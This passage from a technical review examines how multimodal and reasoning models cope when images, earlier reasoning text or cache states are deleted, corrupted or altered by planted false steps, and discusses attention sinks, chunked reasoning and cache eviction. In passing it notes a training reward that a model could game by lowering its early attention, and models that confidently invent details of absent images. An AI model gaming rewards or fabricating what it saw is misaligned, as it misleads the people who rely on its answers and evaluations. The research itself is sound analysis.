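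On LogicVista, the overall loss in accuracy was more than a quarter smaller when the image was removed after 300 tokens rather than 200, but the upper limit on the loss per affected response barely changed. The overall loss may have shrunk only because more responses had ended by then. A better analysis would report accuracy separately for responses still unfinished when the image was removed, along with the original accuracy on the same questions.

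Response length and question format also complicate comparisons between tests. Qwen3-VL-4B averaged only 109 tokens on a HallusionBench question, so 50 tokens is nearly half of a typical response. In a longer response to a logic puzzle, the model may still be setting up the problem after 50 tokens. HallusionBench asks yes/no questions, which a model can often get right by guessing.

Among the Qwen3-VL models, the drop in LogicVista score at 50 tokens grew with model size, from 9.60 points for the 2B model to 23.66 for the 32B model. A higher starting score can't fully explain the larger drop, because the 32B model ended up below the 8B model, which still scored 34.38. Perhaps the 32B model takes longer to get to the details of the image.

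Sammani and Deligiannis report that deleting the video after 50 tokens didn't reduce accuracy. That was true of Qwen3-VL-2B on both video tests, but Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy fell from 68.00 to 62.50 on one of them, MVBench.

### What the two methods test

A reset tests whether the model can finish the answer from the written words alone. Deleting the image doesn't test this, because the text's hidden states may still contain visual information. It only tests whether the model can finish without attending to the image again.

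Another experiment by Sammani and Deligiannis suggests that the states of the text do contain visual information. They removed the image from the last layers of the network for the entire response, rather than deleting it partway through. Removing it from the last five layers of Qwen3-VL-32B lowered the LogicVista score only from 51.56 to 51.12, so any visual information those layers needed must have reached the states of the text in earlier layers. Removing it from the last 15 layers lowered the score to 25.67, so some of that transfer must happen within those 15 layers.

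A good result after deletion therefore doesn't prove that the model was working from its written text. A bad result is more informative, as the low LogicVista score after 50 tokens shows that neither the words nor the internal states behind them contained enough information to replace the image.

Neither team used both methods on the same model, and the teams placed their cuts differently, one by eighths of a chain and the other by tokens. Running both methods on one model at the same cut would show how much the surviving states contribute. Those states contributed a good deal in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues on overridden text records, but they could contribute more or less with images.

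### Answers without any image

Both experiments need a baseline for how well models score with no input, and recent work suggests that this baseline is often high. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models questions about images without supplying the images or mentioning that they were missing. On 200 such questions, the models confidently described details of the nonexistent image more than 60% of the time on average. On six established benchmarks, four models (Claude Opus 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and two versions of Google's Gemini) kept on average 70% to 80% of their accuracy without the images.

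That percentage is a plain ratio, so it includes lucky guesses. On the yes/no questions of one radiology benchmark, random guessing would get 50% right, which is 71% of the score of a model with 70% accuracy. But luck doesn't explain the whole result, because the questions evidently contain patterns that point to the answers. The team also trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on chest X-ray questions without the X-rays, and it outperformed radiologists by more than 10% on average on held-out questions.

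*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) proposes that models give such answers because their training data never contain questions whose image is absent, so they fill in the image that the question makes likely. People also tend to ask about things that are visible in the image. A question about the type of fracture in an X-ray, for example, implies that there is a fracture. Across ten domains, 46.1% of the questions were answered correctly without the image by at least one of five models, though five models also have five chances to guess. The accuracy gained from the image ranged from 1.2 to 77.3 points depending on the domain, so accuracy without the image in one domain is a poor guide to that in another.

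The prompt also affects how accurately a model answers without the image. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and that it should guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tested. A floor measured this way may be too low, which would make recovery look better than it is. When an image disappears mid-answer, nobody tells the model, and its own text still refers to "the figure". The better floor here is therefore the accuracy of a model that answers without the image as if it were there.

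Excluding questions is also an imperfect remedy. Asadi and colleagues removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image, which left about a quarter of each benchmark. On the remaining microscopy questions, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with the images, compared with 61.5% before the exclusion and 20% expected from random guessing among the five options. The exclusion probably removed the questions that the model's habitual guesses got right and left those they got wrong. Sun and colleagues' exclusion could have a similar effect, so their scores apply only to the remaining questions.

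### Forgetting or transcription

Sun and colleagues observed that as a chain of thought grows, the model bases its next step more on the text it has written and less on the image, which they call visual forgetting. They point out that the chain keeps restating terms such as "triangle ABC", while the image appears only once, at the start. In their model, attention to the image fell during reasoning, and the attention maps showed little of it after roughly the first 20% of the tokens. Sammani and Deligiannis found that attention to the image peaked early and then declined in all eight of their models.

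The share can be small from the start, even though images take up much of the context. In *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* (2025), the image made up 8.8% of the tokens but received 0.96% of the attention, averaged over the whole response. (Whether attention weights measure reliance at all is a separate problem.)

Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *ReMAP*, tested the image's influence without relying on attention. They kept a model's written reasoning fixed, scrambled the patches of the image, and checked whether the most probable next token changed. It changed at 11.73% of positions in the first eighth of the reasoning and at 2.25% in the last eighth, so the image had less influence on the later tokens. However, scrambling didn't consistently make the written text less probable, so the smaller influence doesn't mean the model had lost something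 it needed.

The competing explanation is transcription, in which the model writes down what it needs from the image early on and relies little on the image afterwards, much as a student may copy the numbers from a diagram and then work from the page. On this account, attention to the image would decline even in a competent solver.

Suppose a drawing shows a triangle ABC with AB = 6, BC = 8 and an angle of 60° at B. The question gives none of these values and asks for AC. The model begins by writing "AB = 6, BC = 8, and the angle at B is 60°." From there the law of cosines is enough:

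`AC² = 6² + 8² - 2·6·8·cos 60° = 100 - 48 = 52, so AC ≈ 7.2`

If the image is removed after the first sentence, the model loses no information needed for the answer, even under a reset. A correct answer would show that the text was sufficient, not that the model had been ignoring the image.

Now suppose the model writes down the two lengths but not the angle. After a reset, it can derive only AC² = 100 − 96·cos B, which allows any length between 2 and 14. It may assume a right angle and answer 10, with no sign in the prose that anything is missing. After a deletion, it might still get 7.2 if the states of the words "triangle" or "B" contain the angle.

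A misreading is worse in one respect, because the text still looks complete. If the model writes 80° instead of 60°, it gets an answer of about 9.1 and can't discover the mistake without the image. If the image were still there, a model that had stopped consulting it would keep the 80°, while one that was merely working from good notes might check the angle again if something seemed wrong. Removing the image prevents either model from checking, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations.

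There is good evidence that models can put much of what they see into words. In *Perception or Reasoning?* (2026), models described an image without knowing the question and then answered from the description alone. The four models tested scored between 0.1 and 3.4 points lower, averaged across benchmarks, than when they answered from the image. In a real chain of thought, the model knows the question and can pick out the relevant details, but it may also begin calculating before it has written them all down.

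*VLMs Read Aloud* (2026) studied questions about text in images. Letting the models think before they answered improved their accuracy, and most of the improvement came from writing out the text. A transcript that a model wrote without seeing the question provided 71% and 65% of the benefit in the two cases reported. Thinking cut down to the reasoning or the quoted evidence helped only if it still stated the answer.

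In the same work, the experimenters also placed answers in the models' thinking while the image was still there. The models adopted the correct answer 90% and 94% of the time, but adopted a wrong name from the same part of the image only 23% and 37% of the time, so they were evidently still comparing the words with the image. That counts against the strong claim that models follow written text regardless of the image, though a single planted answer is much easier to check than a misread angle hundreds of tokens back.

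Transcription also has limits. *Position* (2025) reports that reasoning in text didn't repair failures of perception on tasks that a model has to solve visually and that are hard to put into words. *When Can Text Replace Vision?* (2026) shows how much detail a good transcript of a diagram needs. Its instructions require all relevant labels, objects, directions and spatial relations, with visible text copied word for word and nothing inferred. A chain of thought rarely contains such a thorough transcript. This may partly explain why early deletion did so much more harm on LogicVista than on HallusionBench, although the difference in response lengths could produce the same pattern.

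### Showing the image again

Showing the image again should help if models lose track of it or if a transcript has gaps or errors. A second look would be useless only if the transcript were complete and correct, as in the first version of the triangle problem. The size of the improvement therefore gives some idea of how often models needed another look and used it.

Tian and colleagues reinserted the image at four points during the reasoning, and average accuracy rose by about 1.5%. Inserting only a sentence such as "I need to see the image" also helped, but less. Attention to the image rose sharply after both. The sentence added no visual information, so the original image must still have been usable. "Forgetting" is therefore a slightly misleading word, since the model had stopped using information that was still available to it.

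Sun and colleagues combined two measures in a method they call Take-along Visual Conditioning. During training, they inserted the image a second time in the middle of example chains, and at test time they did the same with a compressed version. Their comparison of the parts, based on a 7-billion-parameter model and three tests of visual mathematics, separates the two effects:

| Version | MathVista | MathVision | MathVerse | Average |
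|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on the reasoning examples | 63.5 | 19.8 | 31.6 | 38.3 |
| Image repeated in training only | 66.7 | 21.8 | 35.6 | 41.4 |
| Image repeated in training and at test time | 68.1 | 22.7 | 38.9 | 43.2 |

Repeating the image at test time added 1.8 points, and repeating it in training added 3.1. But in the training examples, the team also had the model describe the image again at the point where it was repeated, so some of the benefit may come from better transcription.

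Gains of 1.5 to 1.8 points could mean that most transcripts were already adequate or, less favourably, that the models often ignored the second image. Average gains can't distinguish between these explanations. That would require sorting the chains by whether the needed details were missing, wrong or correctly written down, and comparing the gains across these groups.

Even a clear gain may not come from the content of the image. Jiang and colleagues inserted 16 tokens of visual content at different points in the same chain of thought. The correct content helped more at a later point than at an earlier one, which seems to support the forgetting account. On V*Bench, a test of perception, the log probability of the right answer was 0.177 higher with the later insertion, which makes that answer about 19% more probable. However, at the chosen points, the correct region of the image did no better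 than a random wrong region (a difference of −0.011, with a confidence interval that includes zero). On another test, the right scene clearly did better than a different scene but not significantly better than a scrambled version of itself. Some of the benefit may come from the interruption or from general features of the image, or 16 tokens may be too few to carry the relevant detail.

A second look helps more reliably when it adds new information. In a further experiment, Jiang and colleagues gave the model the region that contained the answer, using 32 tokens in both conditions. Accuracy was 62.30% when the tokens came from the original encoding of the whole image, and 71.73% when the researchers cropped the region and encoded it again at high resolution. In the triangle problem, this is like enlarging a label that was too small to read. The improvement comes from better perception and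 does not require the model to have forgotten anything.

### Training models to keep using the image

Repeating an image uses memory and computation, so several teams have tried to change how models reason instead. *Reflection Anchors for Propagation-Aware Visual Retention in Long-Chain Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) groups existing approaches by whether they mix visual evidence into the chain of thought, direct attention back to the image, or have the model reflect on what it sees.

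Tian and colleagues used GPT-5 to classify one model's wrong answers, and found that 55.23% were perception errors and 33.05% were logic errors. Many of the perception errors disappeared when they stopped the model earlier, which suggests that longer reasoning had led it away from a correct reading of the image. However, they counted an error as recoverable if the model was right at any earlier stopping point, so lucky guesses also count. Their training method inserts true and false statements about the image at points along the chain of reasoning and rewards the model for judging them correctly. It improved average results by 2% to 4% over strong baselines.

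Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Remember-R1*, added three rewards to ordinary reinforcement learning: one for mentioning visible details, one for keeping up attention to the image, and one for attending to the relevant parts of it. The reward for attention is

`reward = 1 + (average attention at the end - average attention at the start)`

A model can increase this reward by raising its attention at the end, as intended, or by lowering it at the start. If attention falls from 30% to 10%, the reward is 0.8, but if it is 10% throughout, the reward is 1.0. The other rewards and the reward for correct answers presumably discourage this shortcut.

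The full method raised a 3-billion-parameter model's score on MathVista from 51.90 to 65.50. Training with a reward for correct answers alone raised it to 60.20, so the three visual rewards account for 5.3 of the 13.6 points gained. Leaving out any one of them lowered the score to about 62. The reward for naming details mattered about as much as the reward for sustained attention, which is hard to explain if fading attention is the only problem. Chen and colleagues also found that correct responses mentioned an average of 20.76 of the visual details on their list, compared with 12.50 for incorrect ones. We would expect this difference if the transcription account were right, although easier images may also be easier to describe.

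*Improving Reasoning in Vision-Language Models via Perception Verified Self-Training* (2026) separates perception from reasoning and trains the model to write an accurate caption of the image in the transcript, then reason from it. In the triangle problem, this would target the missing or misread angle before the calculation begins.

Jiang and colleagues instead trained models to request visual information when they need it, either a summary of all the images or a close-up of one region. Because they could switch the requests off without changing the trained model, they could separate the effect of looking again from the effect of the training. Switching requests on raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score from 63.87% to 66.49% on V*Bench and from 72.69% to 74.31% on MuirBench, which asks about several images at once. On a third set of tests, which also involves several images, its average score rose from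 58.70 to 74.20. How much a model needs another look evidently varies a great deal between tasks, and early notes may be especially likely to fall short on questions that require comparing images.

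## Continuing after earlier text or stored states are lost

A model that loses access to an image can rely on the text it has already written, but it can also lose that text or the stored states behind it. The effect depends on what the lost part provided. The last few sentences are often enough to maintain fluency, meaning grammar, topic and tone. But earlier text also holds information, such as an intermediate result that may appear only once, thousands of tokens back. A model can lose that information and still write fluently. Fluency can also break down for reasons unrelated to missing information.

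### Why the first few tokens matter

A conversation that runs all day produces more stored states than the memory can hold. An obvious remedy is to keep the states of the most recent tokens and delete the rest. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, tried this with Llama-2-13B, a model from Meta, and measured its perplexity on a book of 65,000 tokens:

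`perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ_t log p(x_t | context) )`

N is the number of tokens in the test text. A model that gave every correct next token a probability of 1/5 would have a perplexity of 5, as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens each time.

The model's perplexity was 5158.07 when the cache held only the last 1,024 tokens, and 5.40 when it held the first four tokens and the last 1,020. Replacing the first four tokens with line breaks gave a perplexity of 5.60, so the model needed some tokens at the start of the text, but their content made little difference.

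Lost information can't explain the collapse. The researchers also tried recomputing the states of the recent tokens from the text alone before each new prediction, and perplexity was then about as good as with the four first tokens kept. In the terms used here, a cache reset worked where cache deletion failed, although the model had the same recent words in both cases. A poor result after deletion can therefore mean that the deletion disturbed the attention mechanism, rather than that the model needed the deleted content. (This is less of a worry for the image experiments, where the opening tokens of the prompt stayed in the cache.)

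A head's attention weights must add up to one, so the head has to put weight somewhere even if its query matches nothing in the context. In most layers of Llama-2-7B, the 4,096th token often gave more than half of its attention to the first token. Xiao and colleagues call tokens that receive this weight attention sinks. The first token can serve as a sink for all later tokens because they can all attend to it.

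Suppose the first token takes 80% of a head's weight and its value vector is close to zero. Let v_rest be the weighted average of the other values:

`before deletion: 0.8 · v_first + 0.2 · v_rest ≈ 0.2 · v_rest`

`after deletion: 1.0 · v_rest`

The head's output becomes five times as large, although the relevant content is the same. If this happens in many heads at once, later layers receive states unlike any they were trained on.

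The damage varied widely, even among 2023 models. Losing the first tokens raised perplexity from 9.59 to 3359.95 in Llama-2-7B, but only from 12.12 to 17.90 in Falcon-7B.

In the later paper *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) investigated why models learn sinks. They looked at a head in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the start-of-text token. Because that token had the smallest value vector, attending to it lets the head do almost nothing most of the time. They argue that deep models need such idle heads because repeated attention mixes the tokens' states until they are hard to tell apart. If so, larger models should have more of them. In Llama 3.1, about 46% of heads in the 8-billion-parameter version put at least 80% of their attention on the first token, compared with 78% in the 405-billion-parameter version.

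Barbero and colleagues also changed a single word of a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best". The change spread much further through the states of other tokens when the start-of-text token was missing. Attention sinks, such as this token, might therefore help models cope with damaged prompts. But removing a model's usual sink may make it malfunction more generally, and the wider spread could be a symptom of that. In small models trained with the start-of-text token always in first place, removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56, which corresponds to a rise in perplexity from 15 to about 1,900. Models trained without a fixed first token used whatever token came first as a sink, and performed almost as well without the start-of-text token.

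*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces attention sinks to a few early feed-forward blocks that give certain tokens extremely large activations. Normalisation then turns these activations into nearly the same vector, whatever the token was. The resulting keys barely differ between prompts, so attention heads can learn queries that match them. This would explain why line breaks worked almost as well as the original words.

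Sinks are not inevitable, however. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiplied each head's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the current token:

`gated output = output · σ(xW)`

Here x is the token's state, W holds learned weights, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. When the gate is near zero, a head adds little to the output, so it doesn't need to direct its attention to any particular token. The average share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and the gated models did better on texts longer than those in training, by more than 10 points on one test. Barbero and colleagues had argued that sinks are necessary for learning to use long contexts. The gated models' results suggest that heads instead need a way to stay inactive, and that a sink is only one way to provide it.

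### Fluent text without the lost facts

Keeping the first four tokens repairs the attention weights. It doesn't bring back anything that stood in the thousands of deleted tokens between them and the recent text. Xiao and colleagues tested this with a long list of lines in which the model had to look up an earlier one. They varied the distance to the answer and the size of the cache, and always kept the first four tokens:

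| Distance to the answer | Cache of 2,048 | Cache of 4,096 | Cache of 8,192 | Cache of 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 460 tokens | 85.80% | 84.60% | 81.15% | 77.65% |
| 1,840 tokens | 75.30% | 77.15% | 76.40% | 73.80% |
| 2,300 tokens | 0.00% | 61.60% | 50.10% | 40.50% |
| 4,600 tokens | 0.00% | 0.00% | 62.75% | 46.90% |
| 9,200 tokens | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 45.70% |
| 18,400 tokens | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

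Accuracy drops to zero once the answer has left the cache. The surviving states could have preserved some information about the deleted lines, as they did for the overridden records in Zhou and colleagues' work, but here either they preserved nothing useful or the model couldn't extract what they preserved. Guessing evidently never produced the right answer either, so the no-input floor and R are both zero.

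The same method loses no accuracy when the task doesn't need the old text. In another test, the researchers joined thousands of multiple-choice science questions into one stream. Llama-2-13B-Chat answered 80.89% of the easier set correctly when it kept the first four tokens' states along with recent ones, compared with 78.16% when it received each question separately. With only recent states, it scored 0.25%, far below chance, because its output was too incoherent to contain an answer. Keeping the four tokens restored both fluency and accuracy because no question depended on the earlier text.

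Perplexity is a poor measure of recovery because most tokens in a book are predictable from the preceding page, and the few that depend on a name from chapter one barely affect the average.

### What the remaining text has to contain

Suppose a model has derived twelve numbers during a longer solution and must add them: 7, 12, 5, 9, 14, 3, 8, 11, 6, 10, 4 and 13. The total is 102. The model worked out the numbers itself, so they appear only in its own text. After it has added the first six, someone deletes everything except the last line and resets the cache.

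| The remaining line | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| "The first six make 50. Still to add: 8, 11, 6, 10, 4, 13." | Finish correctly: 50 + 52 = 102 |
| "47 + 3 = 50. Now the seventh number." | Only guess, because the other six numbers are gone |
| "Still to add: 8, 11, 6, 10, 4, 13." | Reach 52, without the first half |

Deleting the list does no harm in the first case, but it makes the model fail in the other two. The second case may not look like a failure, because the model can write "The seventh number is 9, so we get 59" and continue step by step to a wrong total.

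In general, a remaining piece of text s is sufficient if the rest of the deleted text would add nothing to it:

`p(answer | question, s) = p(answer | question, all earlier text)`

A process in which the future depends on the past only through the current state is Markovian.

If the question lists the twelve numbers and is still available, the model needs only the running total and its place in the list to continue. Even if it loses both, it can start again at 7 and reach 102 with some extra work. A correct answer after a deletion may therefore come from the surviving text or from redoing the work, and we can't tell which from the answer alone.

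### Reasoning in chunks

Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Markovian Thinker*, made such deletions a routine part of reasoning. In their procedure, which they call Delethink, the model first reasons for up to C tokens as usual. The system then discards everything except the question and the last m tokens, resets the cache, and lets the model write up to C − m more:

`prompt_1 = question`

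`prompt_k = question + last m tokens of chunk k−1`

This repeats until the model finishes or reaches the maximum number of chunks. In the main experiments, C was about 8,000 tokens and m about 4,000, so five chunks allowed 8,000 + 4 × 4,000 = 24,000 tokens of reasoning. The system also permanently attaches the first hundred tokens of reasoning to the question, because they may contain a plan. Any other text stays visible for another 4,000 to 8,000 tokens. If the model needs a result for longer than that, it has to write the result down again.

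Because of the reset, only the written text carries over from one chunk to the next. Aghajohari and colleagues point out that a sliding window that only deletes old states does not guarantee this.

The team trained a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters under this procedure, rewarding it for correct final answers. On three sets of competition mathematics problems, it did better than the same model trained with all 24,000 tokens in view. On science questions and programming, it did as well or slightly better. A model trained to answer within 8,000 tokens, without any later chunks, scored 5.5% lower on the mathematics, so the later chunks helped. After 150 further training steps with room for 96,000 tokens, the chunked model solved 49% of the problems from the 2024 AIME, a demanding American school competition. Its solutions averaged 36,000 tokens, with no more than about 8,000 in view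 at a time.

Models coped surprisingly well even without such training. For three sizes of R1-Distill, a family of open reasoning models from DeepSeek, the scores in percent with one uninterrupted chain of up to 32,000 tokens and with chunks were:

| Model size | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA-Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 29.3 → 37.2 | 23.6 → 29.5 | 33.9 → 34.6 | 19.2 → 19.9 |
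| 7 billion | 54.4 → 64.1 | 40.5 → 47.1 | 50.7 → 50.2 | 37.9 → 39.7 |
| 14 billion | 68.9 → 71.8 | 52.8 → 52.5 | 55.6 → 57.5 | 51.5 → 52.2 |

Most of the gain probably came from the chunked models reasoning for longer, rather than from forgetting itself. Aghajohari and colleagues suggest that a model that sees only a short text behaves as if it had plenty of room left, so it is slower to stop. Consistent with this, a model they had trained on uninterrupted chains of 24,000 tokens gained nearly 4% on AIME 2025 when they switched it to chunks of 8,000 tokens without further training, and less with chunks of 16,000. The scores show that resets did little harm, but they don't measure how much of the discarded text was useless.

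The larger untrained models, GPT-OSS-120B from OpenAI and Qwen3-30B-A3B from Alibaba, needed longer chunks. They kept nearly all of their accuracy with chunks of 16,000 tokens but lost more with chunks of 8,000. With 16,000-token chunks, the OpenAI model solved 161 of the science questions by majority vote, compared with 159 uninterrupted, and the Qwen model solved 138 either way.

The team looked for a task on which the method would fail and chose crosswords, where a solver has to remember every word already in the grid. The chunked models did about as well as usual on 7 × 7 grids but fell behind on 14 × 14 grids. Like the twelve numbers, the words in a large grid form a growing list that the last few thousand tokens may not repeat.

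Two of the team's side experiments bear on how much of the success comes from the surviving text and how much from doing the work again. With chunks of 8,000 tokens, the R1-Distill models did equally well whether the tail was 7,000 tokens long or only 1,000. With chunks of 2,000 tokens and a 1,000-token tail, they did badly and almost never finished within their budget. Tail length can't explain the difference between the two setups with a 1,000-token tail, but the larger chunks left 7,000 tokens for new work and the smaller ones left only 1,000.

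That fits the idea that untrained models often recover by deriving lost results again from the question, which takes more than 1,000 tokens. It also fits the team's own explanation that frequent resets keep returning the model to an early position in the text, where models tend to continue rather than conclude. A direct test would discard the tail as well and restart each chunk from the question alone. Comparing accuracy with and without the tail would then show how much the tail contributes.

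Keeping the last tokens is a crude way to choose what to preserve. In InftyThink, the model instead summarises its reasoning and continues from the summary. *InftyThink+* (2026) develops this method further and compares it with Delethink. A good summary of the addition would be the first line of the table above, whereas the last tokens of a chunk may be any of the three lines.

Discarding text can even help. In *How Recursive Language Models Generalize*, Yang, Li and colleagues compared ordinary chains of thought with models that solve each subproblem in a separate context and pass back only the answer. On problems like those in training, the separation brought little lasting benefit. On longer or more deeply nested problems, the ordinary models' accuracy fell sharply, while that of the others fell much less. One reason was that if an intermediate value happened to equal the final answer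 throughout the training data, a model that could see the value might learn to copy it instead of solving the problem. The models with separate contexts couldn't learn this shortcut when the value had already been discarded.

### Deleting states to save memory

Delethink discards text in large blocks and resets the cache each time. Eviction methods instead delete selected cache entries while a model is reasoning, to stay within a fixed memory budget.

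*The Gating Mechanism of KV Cache Eviction* (2026) compares several methods on Qwen3-8B. The figures here are accuracy and, in brackets, the average number of tokens the model wrote:

| Cache | Math500, larger budget (1,024) | Math500, smaller budget (512) | AIME 2025, larger budget (2,048) | AIME 2025, smaller budget (1,024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, for comparison | 83.2% (5,258) | 83.2% (5,258) | 70.0% (17,845) | 70.0% (17,845) |
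| TriAttention | 86.3% (8,563) | 75.8% (12,056) | 38.3% (23,109) | 19.2% (28,507) |
| R-KV | 81.1% (9,741) | 60.5% (12,757) | 22.9% (27,044) | 12.1% (29,625) |

With the larger budget, a method called Random Attention scored 86.9% on Math500, a set of 500 competition problems, beating the full cache. According to the paper, this suggests that many intermediate states are redundant as long as the states of the problem itself are kept.

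The AIME results limit that conclusion. A budget of 512 is about 10% of a normal Math500 solution, and 2,048 is about 11% of a normal AIME solution, so the two are proportionally similar. Yet TriAttention lost 7.4 points on Math500 and 31.7 on AIME. Harder problems probably have more intermediate results that later steps depend on, and a longer solution leaves more opportunities to lose one.

Recovery takes extra text. *Fewer Tokens, Smaller Cache* (2026) reports that R-KV, at a compression rate of 25%, lengthened the average Math500 solution by 38.8% for one R1-Distill model and by 79.0% for another. In the worst setting, 79.8% of the problems took more text than with a full cache, so a few very long solutions don't explain the average. *Hold Onto That Thought* (2025) also found longer reasoning at small cache budgets. In its comparison, the methods that worked best for reasoning models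 keep the cache entries that have received the most attention so far. The added length is consistent with models deriving lost results again, although some of the text may be repetition.

*KV-Rescue* (2026) reports that severe cache eviction sometimes makes a model write incoherent or repetitive text until it reaches the length limit. The paper attributes much of the lost accuracy to missing context rather than to a lack of ability. In its experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model with an evicted cache and a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a full one made different mistakes, and choosing the better answer on each problem would recover 79% of the loss. That figure is generous, because the choice requires knowing which answer is right, and two attempts beat one even if neither model lacks information. Better evidence comes from having the small model, with the full context, write some of the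 reasoning steps. The pair then recovered 87% of the lost accuracy on average, without knowing the right answers in advance.

Other failures come from losing a few particular cache entries. *Value-Aware Stochastic KV Cache Eviction for Reasoning Models* (2026) identifies a small fraction of entries with unusually large value vectors, and reports that deleting them sends models into repetitive loops. The sink in Gemma had an unusually small value vector, but both cases show that a model can need a cache entry to keep generation stable, whether or not that entry stores a fact the answer requires.

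### Damaged states

Corrupted entries stay in the cache, where they continue to compete for attention. *KV Cache is More Robust Than You Think in Large Language Models* (canarypwn) started from a bug in SGLang, a program for running language models. A faulty configuration made SGLang read stored states from the wrong places in memory, yet GPT-OSS-120B solved 75% of the grade-school word problems in GSM8K, compared with 85% normally.

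The pseudonymous author then damaged the caches of two Qwen2.5 models deliberately, using 100 GSM8K problems. The replacements were random noise, zeros, or states from unrelated prompts:

| Share replaced | 7B, noise | 7B, zeros | 7B, unrelated | 1.5B, noise | 1.5B, zeros | 1.5B, unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 87% | 87% | 66% | 66% | 66% |
| 2% | 2% | 75% | 86% | 0% | 39% | 55% |
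| 10% | 2% | 62% | 81% | 0% | 15% | 41% |
| 30% | 2% | 5% | 50% | 1% | 0% | 7% |
| 50% | 1% | 0% | 10% | 1% | 0% | 2% |

The attention formula plausibly explains the large differences. A key of zeros scores 0 with every query, which becomes exp(0) = 1 in the formula, and a value of zeros adds nothing to the output. A zeroed entry therefore works like a small attention sink, as Xiao and colleagues also observe of an all-zero token placed at the start. A random key, however, can match a query by chance. Among 1,000 ordinary entries with a score of 0, one random key with a score of 10 would take exp(10) / (exp(10) + 1,000), or about 96% of the weight. States from another prompt have ordinary keys, so they act much like irrelevant text, which was also the least harmful kind of damage in Garg and Beck's prompts.

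The test used only 100 problems, so a score of 50% has a standard error of 5 points, and the true figure could easily be anywhere from 40% to 60%. Both models belong to one family, and the problems are easy, with short solutions. The size of the random values probably matters a great deal, because smaller values would produce fewer accidental matches, but canarypwn doesn't report it.

The results for individual layers are even less reliable. Noise in 2% of the entries lowered accuracy to 12% when it was applied to the last seven of the 28 layers, but left accuracy at 86% when it was applied to the seven before them. canarypwn infers that the reasoning happens in the last layers. But damage there also has the fewest remaining layers in which to fade, and the noise may have been larger relative to the normal values in some layers than in others. The figures themselves are also uncertain, since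 noise in 1% of the entries did more harm than noise in 2% in the more robust group of layers.

Academic work supports the general picture but not all of the details. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) simulated hardware faults and found that errors in the cache lowered accuracy by only 0.23 to 0.78 points, depending on the model, and that caches withstood memory faults better than the models' weights did. canarypwn's warning that tiny memory errors could be catastrophic therefore seems too strong for typical faults. The effect varied between layers, but depth alone didn't predict it. In one model, accuracy was 82.50% with faults in layer 8 and 73.33% with faults in layer 9. *Can Transformer Memory Be Corrupted?* (2025) altered stored keys in GPT-2, Llama-2 and Gemma models and reports failures on tasks from question answering to summarisation, as well as less reliable confidence in the models'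 predictions. Robustness therefore depends heavily on the kind and amount of damage.

Partial robustness also makes faults harder to notice. A cache filled with noise produces obvious nonsense, but the SGLang bug lowered the score on a standard test by only ten points, and someone who didn't know the normal score could have concluded that the model itself was weak. Anthropic described a similar difficulty in its 2025 account of faults in its own systems.

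## Recovery from faults inserted into the model's own reasoning

Inserting a false step into a model's reasoning removes little or no information, unlike deleting an image or a cache entry, because the question and the earlier steps are still in the context. The model only has to avoid being misled by the false step, which it can do by noticing the error, solving the problem again from the question, or never using the step.

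### Planting a fault in a correct chain

Von Recum and colleagues tested nine open-weight reasoning models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on 600 mathematics, 231 science and 326 logic problems that all nine had already solved. They cut each model's own successful chain of thought after about 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, changed the text before the cut, and had the same model continue. They used seven kinds of change and generated eight continuations of each altered chain, which gave 168,000 continuations per model on the mathematics problems alone.

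Two of the changes were harmless: a correct next step written by another model, and a paraphrase of the whole chain so far. Two added noise, either by scattering random characters through the last step or by replacing it with a paragraph from Wikipedia. The other three were meant to mislead: a wrong step, a false mathematical fact, and the opening of a chain of thought on an unrelated topic. All except the paraphrase affected only the end of the chain.

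One of the problems asks for a two-digit number N. Putting a 5 in front of it gives a three-digit number that is 12 less than nine times N:

`500 + N = 9N − 12, so 8N = 512 and N = 64`

After 30% of the chain, a 14-billion-parameter R1-Distill model responded as follows:

| Class | Inserted text | How the model continued |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | The new number is 500 plus the original one | Wrote "Wait", tried the number 23, and agreed |
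| Noise | A Wikipedia paragraph about slavery and the US Constitution | Remarked that its problem was about a two-digit number, and went back to it |
| Misleading | Nine times any two-digit number is always 10 less than the number with a 5 in front | Wrote "Wait, no" and restated the condition from the question |

When the inserted text was the start of a chain of thought about bias in machine learning, the model wrote about facial recognition for a while, then wrote that it had gone off track.

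The false fact in the table is easy to reject because the question requires nine times N to be 12 more than the new number, not 10 less. The published example of a wrong step is actually correct, since it states that 500 plus the original number is 12 less than nine times the original number, as the question requires. The helper model that wrote the step was told to write a plausible but false one and failed to do so. A correct answer after such a step counts as recovery although there was no error to recover from, so the recovery rates for wrong steps may be somewhat too high.

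### How often the models recovered

Most models scored close to the maximum in all three domains on the majority measure, which requires at least five correct continuations out of eight. The smallest model did worst, and early changes did more harm than late ones. This timing effect is unsurprising, since every chain originally led to the correct answer and the last tenth of a chain may only restate it.

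The team also inserted up to five wrong steps into the logic problems, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning after each. Accuracy for four of the models was:

| Model | One wrong step | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 63.4% | 48.4% | 45.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 94.2% | 89.4% | 84.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 98.4% | 94.3% | 93.4% |
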